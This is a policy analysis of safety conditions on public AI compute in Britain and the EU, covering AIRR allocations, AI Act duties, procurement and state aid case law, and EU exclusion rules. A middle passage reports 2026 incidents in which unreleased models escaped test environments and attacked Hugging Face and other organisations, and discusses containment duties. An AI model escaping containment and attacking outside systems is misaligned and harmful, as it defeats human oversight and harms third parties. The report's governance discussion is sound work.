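Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies free time on public supercomputers, chiefly Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, handles most of the applications. A separate government programme, Sovereign AI, has offered time to selected start-ups. The allocation sizes below come from the University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*.

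| Route | GPU hours | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | Researchers from universities, industry and other UK organisations |
| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | Small and medium-sized UK companies |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Projects in scientific priority areas |
| Sovereign AI | up to 1 million | Start-ups of strategic importance (round now closed) |

The tests for access to Britain's public AI computing are about usefulness. For Rapid Access, officials check whether a project fits the programme, whether the computing time would add value and whether anything in the applicant's compliance information raises concerns. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* promises access within two weeks. Sovereign AI judges start-ups on strategic relevance, growth prospects, technical quality and need for compute, and also carries out due diligence. For some larger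 awards, UKRI expects applicants to have already used a smaller one to show that their plans are feasible, so Britain already ties some larger allocations to demonstrated competence.

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* require admitted users to obey export controls and, where relevant, the EU AI Act and any British AI laws. Users must also supply information that the university reasonably needs to check compliance, and report any breach of the system's security that they learn of. The terms do not require them to run safety evaluations or report that a model is dangerous. The university can suspend or close accounts, and it can halt a running program to protect the system, other users or its own legitimate interests. It could therefore enforce a safety duty by stopping the job, without having to recover money afterwards.

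In April 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, gave a similar list of remedies in answer to a question about copyright (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They include an investigation by the host university, the loss of computing time and, where appropriate, contractual remedies. Sovereign AI also singles out copyright when it tells start-ups to obey the law.

The British scheme treats safety mainly as a subject for research. The government paid for Isambard-AI partly to support work on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI Project Description*. UKRI's grant to the university, excerpted in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, also requires any necessary ethical approval from the relevant body before the work concerned begins. But the grant defines the project as buying and running the machine and excludes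 users' research, so the ethics clause does not directly cover the models developed on it.

The allocations are small by frontier standards, which may be why officials have not worried more. The illustrative training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would need about 69 million H100-hours. The largest AIRR award would cover about 2 per cent of that, if Isambard's chips are counted as H100s. In *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), Sovereign AI reported more than 200 applications requesting over 67 million hours in total, about enough for that one run. But a small allocation can be enough for a specialised system with dangerous uses, and Sovereign AI's applicants include companies building cybersecurity tools.

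The British state has asked at least one start-up for a financial return. Cosine, a London company that makes AI coding models, received 500,000 hours on Isambard-AI. The programme's venture arm obtained an option to join the company's next funding round, according to *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026).

Britain also supports data centre developers through AI Growth Zones, where the government offers planning help, priority for grid connections and, from April 2027 if the legislation passes, cheaper electricity. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) puts the electricity saving at up to £80 million a year for a 500-megawatt data centre. The discount varies by location, because a data centre in Scotland can use wind power that the grid cannot carry south. The application criteria in the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) cover power,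 water, land, planning, local support and benefits to the area. Neither document sets terms on who may use the chips or for what.

### Proposals for conditions

In 2023, when AIRR was still only a recommendation in an official review, Whittlestone, Avin and other compute-governance researchers asked the British government to build safety conditions into it. Their paper, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, proposed tiered access, in which users who wanted more compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside scrutiny. They argued that the most compute-intensive models develop abilities that are hard to predict and may be harmful. Most users would face no extra duties. UKRI later adopted a similar tiered structure, but it asks users for a track record rather than evidence of responsibility.

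They also suggested that companies report very large training runs and that computing providers check the identity of their biggest customers. Those duties would apply whether or not a company had taken public money, so they are closer to regulation than to subsidy conditions. As a first step, they proposed a voluntary reporting pilot, which they thought several companies would join.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is more concerned with who gains from public compute. Its report *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, Britain and the United States. It warns that badly designed programmes could entrench the largest technology companies and add to the environmental damage from data centres. It recommends that governments explore conditions on user access to stop powerful firms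 from capturing the benefits, and it calls for environmental commitments from both suppliers and users.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology firms, would first repeal federal subsidies for AI companies and data centres. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* sets strict terms for any support that remains, including a ban on share buybacks, a $5 million cap on executive pay, and requirements for renewable energy, union rights and monthly public reporting. None of the terms concerns model safety. For data centres on federal land, the institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for public ownership and would forbid both weapons research and support for the defence industry. Biden's order, by contrast, would have required companies on federal land to help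 apply AI to military and intelligence work.

These aims can also conflict inside a single contract. Bristol's terms require Isambard-AI users to share their useful results with the public, which serves public benefit and limits private capture. But if a project produced a model that could help someone build a weapon, a funder worried about catastrophic risk would want the model kept back. Heavy safety duties could also hurt small firms more than large ones, as Davies and Vipra fear. Tiered access avoids much of this problem because most small users would stay below the threshold.

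AI Now nonetheless gives more thought to enforcement than the others. It wants automatic clawbacks proportional to the breach, with full repayment plus interest for repeat offenders. It praises the CHIPS technology clawback as a model, but complains that many other CHIPS conditions were never binding. It would count a company's subsidiaries and joint ventures together so that none could be used to dodge a limit, and it would not accept a company's own word as proof of compliance. Officials would check job promises against unemployment-insurance wage records, and claims about electricity costs against audited utility bills. Safety evaluations are harder to check against outside records, because the developer usually holds the model and often the only record of the test.

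## What could a funder demand beyond the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act already requires some of what these proposals would. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. A funder gains little by repeating these duties in a contract, but it can usefully add conditions where the Act doesn't apply or where lawyers dispute whether it does. This includes much of the work on a subsidised cluster, because it happens before anyone releases a model.

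### What the Act and its Code of Practice require

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (a "provider" in the Act) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission says this threshold is under review. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission's panel of independent experts can prompt such a designation by majority vote.

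Article 55 of the Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four extra duties. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission's AI Office, gives more detail on how to meet them.

| Duty | In the Act | In the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | Use independent outside evaluators as well, with some exceptions |
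| Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks from development, release or use | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable by criteria the developer has set |
| Serious incidents | Report them without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | Guard against insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the developer expects |

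Developers must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, the shortest deadline, and serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, within five. The cybersecurity duty is awkward for developers who rent chips, because they are responsible for physical infrastructure that the operator controls. A developer using a gigafactory can meet this duty only if the operator's contract and practices allow it.

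*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis for the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that signatories to the Code must assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties, but have to show compliance in some other way.

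Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, removed that option. A funder can still hold a recipient to the Code's measures by contract, whether or not the recipient has signed the Code. The amendments left the four duties unchanged but delayed other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

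### What the Commission can do about a breach

The AI Office can demand documents from a provider, evaluate its model and ask for changes. Under *Article 93* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. He is right that Article 93 provides only for a request, but under *Article 101* of the Act the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with €10 million in revenue could therefore be fined up to one and a half times its annual sales.

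Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that providers can also be fined just for refusing information or blocking an evaluation. The EU had asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone for refusing. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, now covers the technical means of access and the selection of independent experts. A funder that wanted its own right to test models could copy much of that procedure.

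The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its files. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover until it cooperates. These powers apply to "operators", a term the AI Act uses for firms that make, sell or use AI, not for data centre owners. An inspector who wanted the logs of a training run in a gigafactory might therefore find them in a building whose owner is not covered by these powers. A funder could close that gap by requiring the company that runs the gigafactory to admit the inspector.

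### How quickly a gigafactory reaches the threshold

The first phase of the smallest gigafactory in the tender has 25,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose one developer uses all of them for a single training run:

- peak speed of one chip: 10¹⁵ operations a second
- share of peak achieved in practice: 35 per cent
- speed of the cluster: 25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 8.75 × 10¹⁸ operations a second
- time to reach 10²⁵ operations: 10²⁵ ÷ (8.75 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.14 million seconds, or about 13 days

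The result depends heavily on the share of peak speed the chips reach. At 25 per cent the run takes 18.5 days, and at 50 per cent a little over nine. The calculation also assumes that no chip fails and no other customer is using the machines. It counts only this run, whereas the Act's threshold covers all the computation used to train a model, including later fine-tuning. JUPITER, an existing public supercomputer with slightly fewer chips, could produce a systemic-risk model in just under 14 days if its managers gave one project the whole machine.

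The run uses about 7.9 million chip-hours, which would cost €16 million at the earlier example's price of €2 per chip-hour. The first €200 million of public purchases at one such gigafactory would pay for 12 runs of this size.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after it learns that a model will cross the threshold. A developer that decided on the run the day training began could lawfully notify the Commission after training had ended. A funder knows earlier, because it has to approve the 7.9 million hours. It can also set its own threshold for requiring a safety plan. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶, the same cluster would take about 132 days to reach it, and a funder might not want to wait that long before asking for a plan.

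### Work before release, and models that never leave the company

The Act does not cover "any research, testing or development activity" on a model until the model goes on the market or into service. It also excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. These exclusions are in tension with Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development. According to Pistillo, a developer's duties can reach back into the training period if it is going to release the model, but the Act may never apply if it keeps the model for itself.

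That second situation matters because companies use models internally before release and sometimes instead of it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo reads the Act as generally starting to apply when staff begin to use a model in their work, unless the company developed the model and uses it only for scientific research. A model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would lose the exemption. The hardest case is a model used for AI research, since the company can argue that this is scientific research even if its purpose is commercial. Pistillo regards the general question of whether the Act covers internal use as open, and contrasts the Act with California's SB 53, which explicitly covers it.

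The European Commission leans towards wider coverage. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to systemic-risk models. This helps the Commission when a company's staff use a powerful model every day, but less when the model is still being tested, because the company can argue that it has not put anything into service.

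The dispute became practical in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By early September the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews first reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.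 On 9 October it convened its expert panel for a special meeting on loss of control.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

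The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition fits poorly with an agent that escapes and attacks a real company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot leave escapes by experimental agents unregulated. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks lawmakers would have to update it if the exemption turns out to cover such escapes. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Lagodinsky replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

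A funder can write a contract in which the duty to test, contain and report starts at a given number of chip-hours, whether the developer calls the work research, testing or deployment. For a company's own use of an AI system, the Act refers to use "in the Union", so an American laboratory testing a model in America can dispute whether that part of the definition covers it. That is harder to dispute for work done in a gigafactory, because EU lawmakers require gigafactories to be in a member state.

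Academic users may have the opposite problem. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models alongside their papers, on platforms such as Hugging Face or GitHub, may become liable under the Act despite the exemption. They would face the same rules as large companies but lack the time, money or expertise to comply. EuroHPC's planned competition for open models makes this more likely, because winners must make their models widely available. For these recipients, a funder might do more good by paying for testing than by adding another duty.

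### Smaller models, modified models and data centres

Developers of most general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations have only basic paperwork duties, and developers of specialised models may not have even those. A model trained only to design proteins is not general-purpose, so Article 55 does not require its developer to check whether it could help design a toxin, however much computation the training used. A funder can instead define the risk by subject and, for example, ask for a check on any project that trains on sequences from dangerous viruses.

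Modified models are a less obvious gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model does not automatically take on a provider's duties. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a rule of thumb that the firm becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For an open model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, that limit is about 1.7 × 10²⁵. A firm could therefore use another 10²⁵ operations, equal to the whole 13-day run above, to make the model better at finding software flaws without becoming a provider. The original provider would still have duties for the original model, but nobody would clearly have them for the new ability.

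The Act places few requirements on computing operators. It does not require a data centre to identify large customers, keep records of big training runs or tell anyone that a run has crossed the threshold. An operator has duties under the Act when it offers its own AI services, as gigafactory operators will. Rules for the far larger business of renting out chips would have to come from a contract or a new law.

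### What a public buyer may ask of its supplier

A government can write all this into a contract only within the limits of EU law, the first of which comes from procurement rules. EuroHPC JU runs the gigafactory tender under the Financial Regulation, the EU's rulebook for spending its budget, while national buyers follow a 2014 directive. Under both, the quality criteria for choosing a winner must be linked to the subject of the contract. The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted this requirement in cases about buses, electricity and coffee.

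In *Concordia Bus* (2002), Helsinki had given extra points in a tender for bus services to bids offering vehicles with low emissions and little noise. A losing bidder complained that almost no company except the city's own had the gas-powered buses needed to earn all the points. The Court ruled for the city, holding that a buyer may use such criteria if they relate to the contract, appear in the tender documents, do not give the buyer unlimited discretion and respect equal treatment. A criterion is not discriminatory just because few firms can satisfy it. A strict safety criterion would therefore not be unlawful merely because only two or three consortia could score well on it.

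The electricity case, *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), is less favourable to funders. Austria was buying about 22.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year for its federal offices in one province. It awarded points for the amount of renewable electricity that bidders could supply beyond that, which would go to other customers. The Court held that this criterion had no link to the contract. It added that a buyer may not use a criterion if it has no effective way to verify what bidders tell it. This second rule could cause difficulty for AI safety conditions. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would fail because no official could check it, but a promise to keep tamper-evident records of every large computing job would be much more likely to be allowed.

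In the coffee case, usually known as *Max Havelaar* (2012), a Dutch province had asked for coffee and tea with two named labels, one for fair trade and one for organic farming. The Court accepted that a buyer may care how a product was made, even if this leaves no trace in the product itself. But it held that the province should have set out the standards behind the labels and accepted other proof that a supplier met them. By analogy, a tender should list the safety measures it wants and let a company that has not signed the Code of Practice prove that it takes them, rather than simply require a signature. The province had also asked suppliers to show that they did business in a socially responsible way, which the Court found too vague. The preamble to the 2014 directive goes further and rules out criteria about a firm's general corporate policy. A requirement to run specified tests on every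 model trained with the subsidised hours therefore has a much better chance of being lawful than a requirement to have a good safety policy.

These cases concern the purchase from the operator. When EuroHPC gives hours to a developer, it is not buying anything, so the link requirement does not apply in the same form. It still has to treat comparable applicants alike and keep its demands in proportion to the risk. A month of outside testing might be reasonable for a project with 8 million chip-hours but excessive for a university group with 5,000. The tiered access proposed for Britain would avoid most such mismatches. The Council of the European Union also guarantees small firms free access, which sets another limit. The Governing Board can probably ask such a firm to test its own model, but if it charged the firm for testing as a condition of access, the access would no longer be free.

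### Security grounds

Article 136 of the EU's Financial Regulation lets EU bodies set special conditions for awards that affect security or public order, especially those involving strategic assets. These conditions usually concern where a company is established, who controls it and where its equipment comes from. The EuroHPC regulation follows the same approach. The Council requires each hosting agreement to protect the Union's strategic interests and to allow effective and proportionate scrutiny of the gigafactory. It also lets the Governing Board write specific rules for the EU's computing hours when a project relates to security.

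A model that can break into computer systems is plainly a security matter in the ordinary sense, but the legal sense may be narrower because the drafters were thinking mainly about foreign control. An official who wanted to use these provisions for AI safety would have a strong case for covering theft of model weights. The case would be reasonable for agents that attack outside networks, which the Commission is already discussing with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and weak for biased or unreliable outputs. EU courts read security exceptions strictly, so a funder should be able to identify a specific threat and explain why a milder condition would not address it.

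### State aid and the Hinkley Point C principle

State aid law applies to the national part of the money but not to funds that an EU body spends directly. If a government buys computing hours at a market price after an open tender, the purchase is normally not aid, because the operator gets no special advantage. Giving those hours to a company for free can be aid to that company. A government may give a firm up to €300,000 over three years without the Commission's approval, enough for 150,000 hours at €2 each. The 13-day run would take more than 50 times as many. A government that wanted to support it on its own would have to fit the award into a standing exemption, such as those for research, or ask the Commission to approve it.

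The Hinkley Point C judgment limits what aid the Commission may approve. Britain had promised a nuclear power station support that included a guaranteed electricity price for 35 years. The Commission approved this in 2014 and Austria sued. In 2020 the Court of Justice rejected Austria's appeal but held that the Commission cannot approve aid for an activity that breaches EU environmental law. In 2025 Austria won a related case about the Paks II nuclear plant in Hungary. The Court annulled the Commission's approval because the Commission had not checked whether Hungary was allowed to award the construction contract without a tender.

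If the Court's reasoning in Hinkley Point C extends to the AI Act, as it probably does, a government could not lawfully subsidise a training project that breaches the Act. National officials would then have a reason to ask for proof of compliance before granting free computing hours, and competitors would have an argument in court if they didn't. But the reasoning applies only where there is a breach, and there is none if the research exemption covers the project, or if the project produces a specialised model or a modification below the one-third guideline. A funder that wants safety tests in those cases has to require them itself.

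National governments face another constraint, because lawmakers intended the Act to stop member states from imposing their own restrictions on the development and use of AI. A voluntary contract is hard to describe as a restriction, since a developer can turn down the subsidised computing time. A government would weaken that argument if it insisted on tests by its own national institute and refused equally good results from another member state.

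### All users, or only the public hours?

Public money will buy perhaps 9 per cent of a small gigafactory's first-phase capacity, so it matters a great deal whether a duty can cover the rest. The electricity case suggests that it can't, because other customers' training runs are in much the same position as the surplus renewable power that Austria was not buying.

There are two good replies. First, EuroHPC JU is buying more than computing hours. The tender's stated purpose is to select consortia that will "establish and operate" gigafactories, and each gigafactory must be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI". A rule about how the whole site operates is more closely linked to that contract than surplus power was to Austria's contract to supply its offices. Second, the tender already has such a rule, because the user screening described earlier applies to everyone.

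The other reply comes from the summer's incidents. Public and commercial users will share buildings, networks and staff. If a commercial customer's agent escapes from its test environment inside a gigafactory, the hospital data and start-up models on neighbouring machines could be among its first targets. Containing risky experiments is therefore part of the security the public buyer is paying for. This would justify site-wide duties to isolate experiments, report escapes and identify customers who run very large jobs. It would not easily justify a duty to test a commercial customer's model for knowledge of biological weapons, because that danger arises after the model has left the site.

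Procurement law limits what a buyer can put in a tender. The Council could avoid this limit by writing a site-wide safety duty into the EuroHPC regulation as a condition of support for any gigafactory, as it did with the prior approval of sensitive foreign customers.

### Adding a duty after the award

A funder has limited scope to add a duty that it left out of the tender. In *pressetext* (2008), a case about a contract with an Austrian news agency, the Court held that a buyer needs a new tender for a change that might have attracted other bidders or led to a different winner if it had been in the original tender. A duty to isolate dangerous experiments across an entire site could cost enough to have either effect. Buyers can avoid a new tender by including a review clause, which sets out in advance what may change, when and within what limits.

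Lot 2 has closed, so its bidders have already priced their offers on the published terms. Lot 1 remains open until February, so EuroHPC could still correct its documents, provided that it told every bidder and left enough time to respond. If the correction were large enough to attract different companies, EuroHPC would have to restart the procedure. Smaller details, such as how an operator should log or isolate public users' jobs, can be set in the separate contracts for each order of computing time, as long as those contracts do not rewrite the main terms. If lawmakers extend the AI Act to testing, the duty to obey applicable law will automatically cover the new rules.

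Duties on developers are easier to add, because each allocation of free computing hours is a new decision. The Governing Board could adopt a testing rule for the EU's hours while the consortia are still installing their machines, and apply it to every later applicant.

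## Do eligibility rules keep unsuitable recipients out?

European eligibility rules rarely exclude anyone. Officials have applied them well when they could check a fact in a register or remove one item from a plan, and poorly when they relied mainly on the applicant's own account. Examples include the environmental test for the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund and the EU's blacklist of unreliable recipients. The EU's *Chips Act* (2023), which supports semiconductor manufacturing, also imposes duties on companies that pass its entry test.

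### "Do no significant harm"

After the pandemic, the EU offered its member states up to €723.8 billion in grants and loans through the Recovery and Resilience Facility. Each government submitted a plan of investments and reforms, which the European Commission graded on eleven criteria. One criterion was that no measure in the plan could do significant harm to the EU's environmental objectives, which include limiting climate change and protecting biodiversity. The Commission could grade most criteria A, B or C, but it could grade this one only A or C, and a single C was enough for it to reject the plan.

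Governments supplied the evidence themselves by filling in a checklist for every measure, explaining how they would avoid significant harm. Commission officials reviewed the answers and asked for more information or changes. By June 2022 the Commission had approved 25 national recovery plans, rejected none and was still assessing Hungary's, according to the European Court of Auditors' report *The Commission's assessment of national recovery and resilience plans* (2022).

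The rule kept some unsuitable items out, even though every measure passed. The auditors checked 42 measures in six countries and agreed with the Commission that none was likely to do significant harm. They also found that the Commission had told several governments to drop parts of measures that broke the rule, and that the governments had done so. The pass rate doesn't reflect these refusals because talks began before governments formally submitted their plans, and a government with billions at stake had little reason to defend one item that broke the rule.

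However, a government could still pay for a dropped item with other money. For example, if officials had new gas boilers removed from a plan to renovate schools, the government could buy the boilers for those schools from its national budget.

The checklists also contained no estimate of how much harm a measure might do. An official might read that a new road would have a limited effect on a wetland, but not how many hectares it would drain. The auditors found it hard to judge whether the explanations and promised remedies were sufficient.

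Some measures passed only because the government promised a remedy. The Commission pays a country when it reaches the milestones and targets in its plan, and the auditors found that these did not always include the remedies. If a road's approval depended on building wildlife crossings, but the only milestone was opening the road, the country could collect its money without building them, and the Commission would have no legal basis to insist on them.

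The other criteria had problems that also arise in grading safety plans. Every plan got a B for its cost estimates, although the Commission had found more and worse shortcomings in some than in others. An A was so hard to earn, and a plan had to be so poor to get a C, that almost any plan would get a B. Governments also had to show that they could prevent fraud, but the Commission based its assessment partly on descriptions of control systems that governments had not yet set up.

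### The EU's blacklist

Since 2016 the Commission has kept a blacklist of unreliable recipients, the Early Detection and Exclusion System (EDES). An official who finds that a firm is insolvent or has not paid its taxes can add the firm to the list directly. In cases of fraud, grave professional misconduct or serious breach of an EU contract, the official usually has to consult a panel with an independent chair, which hears the firm and recommends what to do. Firms on the list cannot get new EU money for up to five years.

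The EU's Early Detection and Exclusion System (EDES) covers money that the Commission spends itself or through partners such as the European Investment Bank, which was about a quarter of EU spending in 2020. National authorities pay out the rest, and they do not have to consult EDES. EuroHPC runs the gigafactory tender under the Financial Regulation that governs EDES, so it can apply the same grounds for exclusion to bidders.

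At the end of 2020 the list had 448 names, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Protecting the EU budget* (2022). Of these, 430 were listed for insolvency or bankruptcy, and such firms are unlikely to apply for EU money anyway. The other 18 were listed for serious breach of contract (ten), grave professional misconduct (six), and fraud or other crimes (two).

| | EU (EDES) | US federal government | World Bank Group |
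|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded recipients, leaving out insolvency | 18 | 140,000 | 1,250 |
| Related budget, 2020 | €39 billion | €5,500 billion | €46 billion |
| Exclusions per €1 billion | 0.5 | 25 | 27 |

At the American rate, the EU would have excluded about 1,000 recipients. The three bodies fund very different things, as the auditors acknowledge, so the gap does not measure how much fraud the EU missed. But the Commission's own files also suggest that it excludes too few recipients. Between 2016 and mid-2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, closed 143 investigations that found suspected fraud or irregularities in directly managed spending. Officials excluded ten of the recipients involved, five of them for bankruptcy. Officials can also flag a suspect for up to a year while they collect evidence, but of the 90 flags that closed by the end of 2020, 62 had simply expired.

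The exclusion list works well for the recipients it names. The auditors compared it with the Commission's accounts and found no new funding for any of them. But the Commission has difficulty identifying who should be listed. It spreads this job across many officials, and the departments that the auditors reviewed had no specialists in it. Of its 56 departments and executive agencies, 39 had never listed anyone except for insolvency. Criminal records are often closed to Commission staff, business registers may charge fees or exist only in the national language, and the EU has no single identification number for companies. Insolvency is easier to check because all four countries in the audit publish it. Officials therefore listed recipients for insolvency, although that ground protects the budget least.

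For most of the other grounds, officials rely heavily on a "declaration on honour", a signed statement by the applicant that none of them applies. A fraudster can sign one too, and an official with a signed form on file may see no reason to look further. The Commission's department for international partnerships did not require supporting documents for grants under €60,000, or even a declaration for those under €15,000. The auditors objected that the EU had introduced the blacklist to stop unsuitable recipients before payment, and that relying on declarations means finding them afterwards.

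Asking applicants for more paperwork only partly solves the problem, because they can falsify that too. Officials who want better evidence have to get it from someone other than the applicant. The European Commission's *37th Annual Report on the protection of the European Union's financial interests* (2026) reports that more than half of the fraud cases in rural development subsidies concern the application or its supporting documents, and that falsified proofs are the most frequent pattern. Risk analysis, in which officials use warning signs in the data to choose whom to check, still contributes little to detecting fraud in these subsidies.

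A signed declaration is still useful if someone later discovers that it was false, because the funder then has clear grounds for a penalty. The European Commission's *Early-Detection and Exclusion System (EDES)* (2025) lists eight recommendations that the system's panel made in 2024, four of them new exclusions. The panel recommended excluding one recipient for 30 months because it had misrepresented whether it met the eligibility criteria and had broken its grant conditions. In another case of misrepresentation, it recommended no exclusion. The panel cannot investigate, and 90 per cent of the cases it received in 2024 drew on reports from OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. EDES therefore depends on an outside investigator, and AI funding has no equivalent of OLAF for false safety claims.

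The system has improved somewhat since the 2022 audit. Officials can now exclude a recipient that deliberately resists an audit without good reason, which would be useful against a developer that locked out evaluators. The European Commission has also revised the panel's rules to allow a faster procedure. From 2028, EDES will also cover some of the money that national authorities manage.

Officials might be able to use EDES against a developer that breaks the AI Act, because grave professional misconduct includes violations of applicable law. In late 2024, the EU's General Court allowed officials to rely on a competition authority's decision against a firm, although a national court had suspended enforcement of that decision during an appeal. By analogy, a funder might not have to wait for a developer to exhaust its appeals against an AI Act fine. In another judgment from late 2024, the Court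 annulled an exclusion based on an arbitration award that held two firms jointly liable for defects in an EU-funded project, because officials had not assessed the excluded firm's own conduct. If a gigafactory consortium breached a safety duty, EuroHPC would have to show that a member was itself at fault before blacklisting it. Both judgments went to appeal.

### A status that brings duties

Under the Chips Act, a semiconductor plant counts as "first-of-a-kind" if it is new or upgraded and offers "a dimension of innovation not yet present in the EU market", according to a Commission notice republished by IEU Monitoring. Its owner can then apply to the Commission to have it recognised as an integrated production facility or as an open EU foundry, which makes chips for other companies. Either status brings simpler permitting and priority access to pilot lines, where firms test new production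 methods.

This test looks easier to check than a promise to avoid harm, because officials can find out from sources other than the applicant whether a European factory already uses a particular process. But almost any new factory is the first of some kind, so the test's strictness depends on how different the innovation has to be. The Commission granted the status for the first time in October 2025, to four projects, according to Design & Reuse's *Milestone in strengthening Europe's semiconductor manufacturing capacity under Chips Act reached* (2025). That figure counts only successful applications, so it would leave out any company that officials had talked out of applying.

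The duties attached to a subsidy are more interesting than the test for receiving it. In August 2024 the Commission approved €5 billion of German State aid for a chip plant in Dresden owned by ESMC, a joint venture led by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Germany had to prove a funding gap, meaning that the plant would not be built without the aid and that the aid was no larger than necessary. ESMC agreed to share profits above current expectations with Germany and to open the plant to European customers, including small firms and start-ups (European Commission, 2024).

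ESMC also agreed to accept priority-rated orders. If the EU formally declares a chip shortage a crisis, the Commission can require the plant to make crisis-relevant products ahead of its other orders. According to EU Reporter's version of the announcement, the company promised to apply for open EU foundry status and to meet all the duties attached to it, including investing in next-generation chips and training workers.

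The timing helped Germany and the Commission. A company still waiting for approval of €5 billion has a strong reason to agree to conditions, and a duty that applies only in a crisis places little burden on it at signing. The European Commission (2026) later approved a €76 million German grant to QuantumDiamonds, a maker of chip inspection systems, with a similar package of priority orders, access for small firms and profit sharing. The grant was about 1.5% of the size of ESMC's, so officials seem to have a standard set of terms they can reuse for much smaller awards.

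Under the Chips Act, the Commission may withdraw the status if the application contained incorrect information or the plant no longer meets the requirements. The owner then loses the benefits but must keep accepting priority orders for the period originally set, so it cannot escape that duty by letting the status lapse. The threat of withdrawal is fairly weak once a plant is running, because by then the owner has its permits. The State aid decision governs the aid separately. These rules may not last, since the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal published in June, would replace the law.

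### Requiring a published safety framework

If EuroHPC gave subsidised compute only to developers with a published safety framework, like the safety policy in the hypothetical contract at the start, it would exclude few of the companies that train the largest models. Those that signed the Code of Practice have already committed to drawing up such a framework. The rule would mostly affect start-ups and university groups, many of which could adapt another developer's framework in a few days.

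Officials could try to grade the frameworks instead of only checking that they exist, but they would have the same trouble the recovery fund had with its checklists, and nearly every developer would probably get a B. A developer might write that it will "apply appropriate safeguards" if a model becomes dangerous, and the official would have no figure to compare that with. Many frameworks would also describe procedures that the developer has never had to use, just as governments described control systems they had yet to build.

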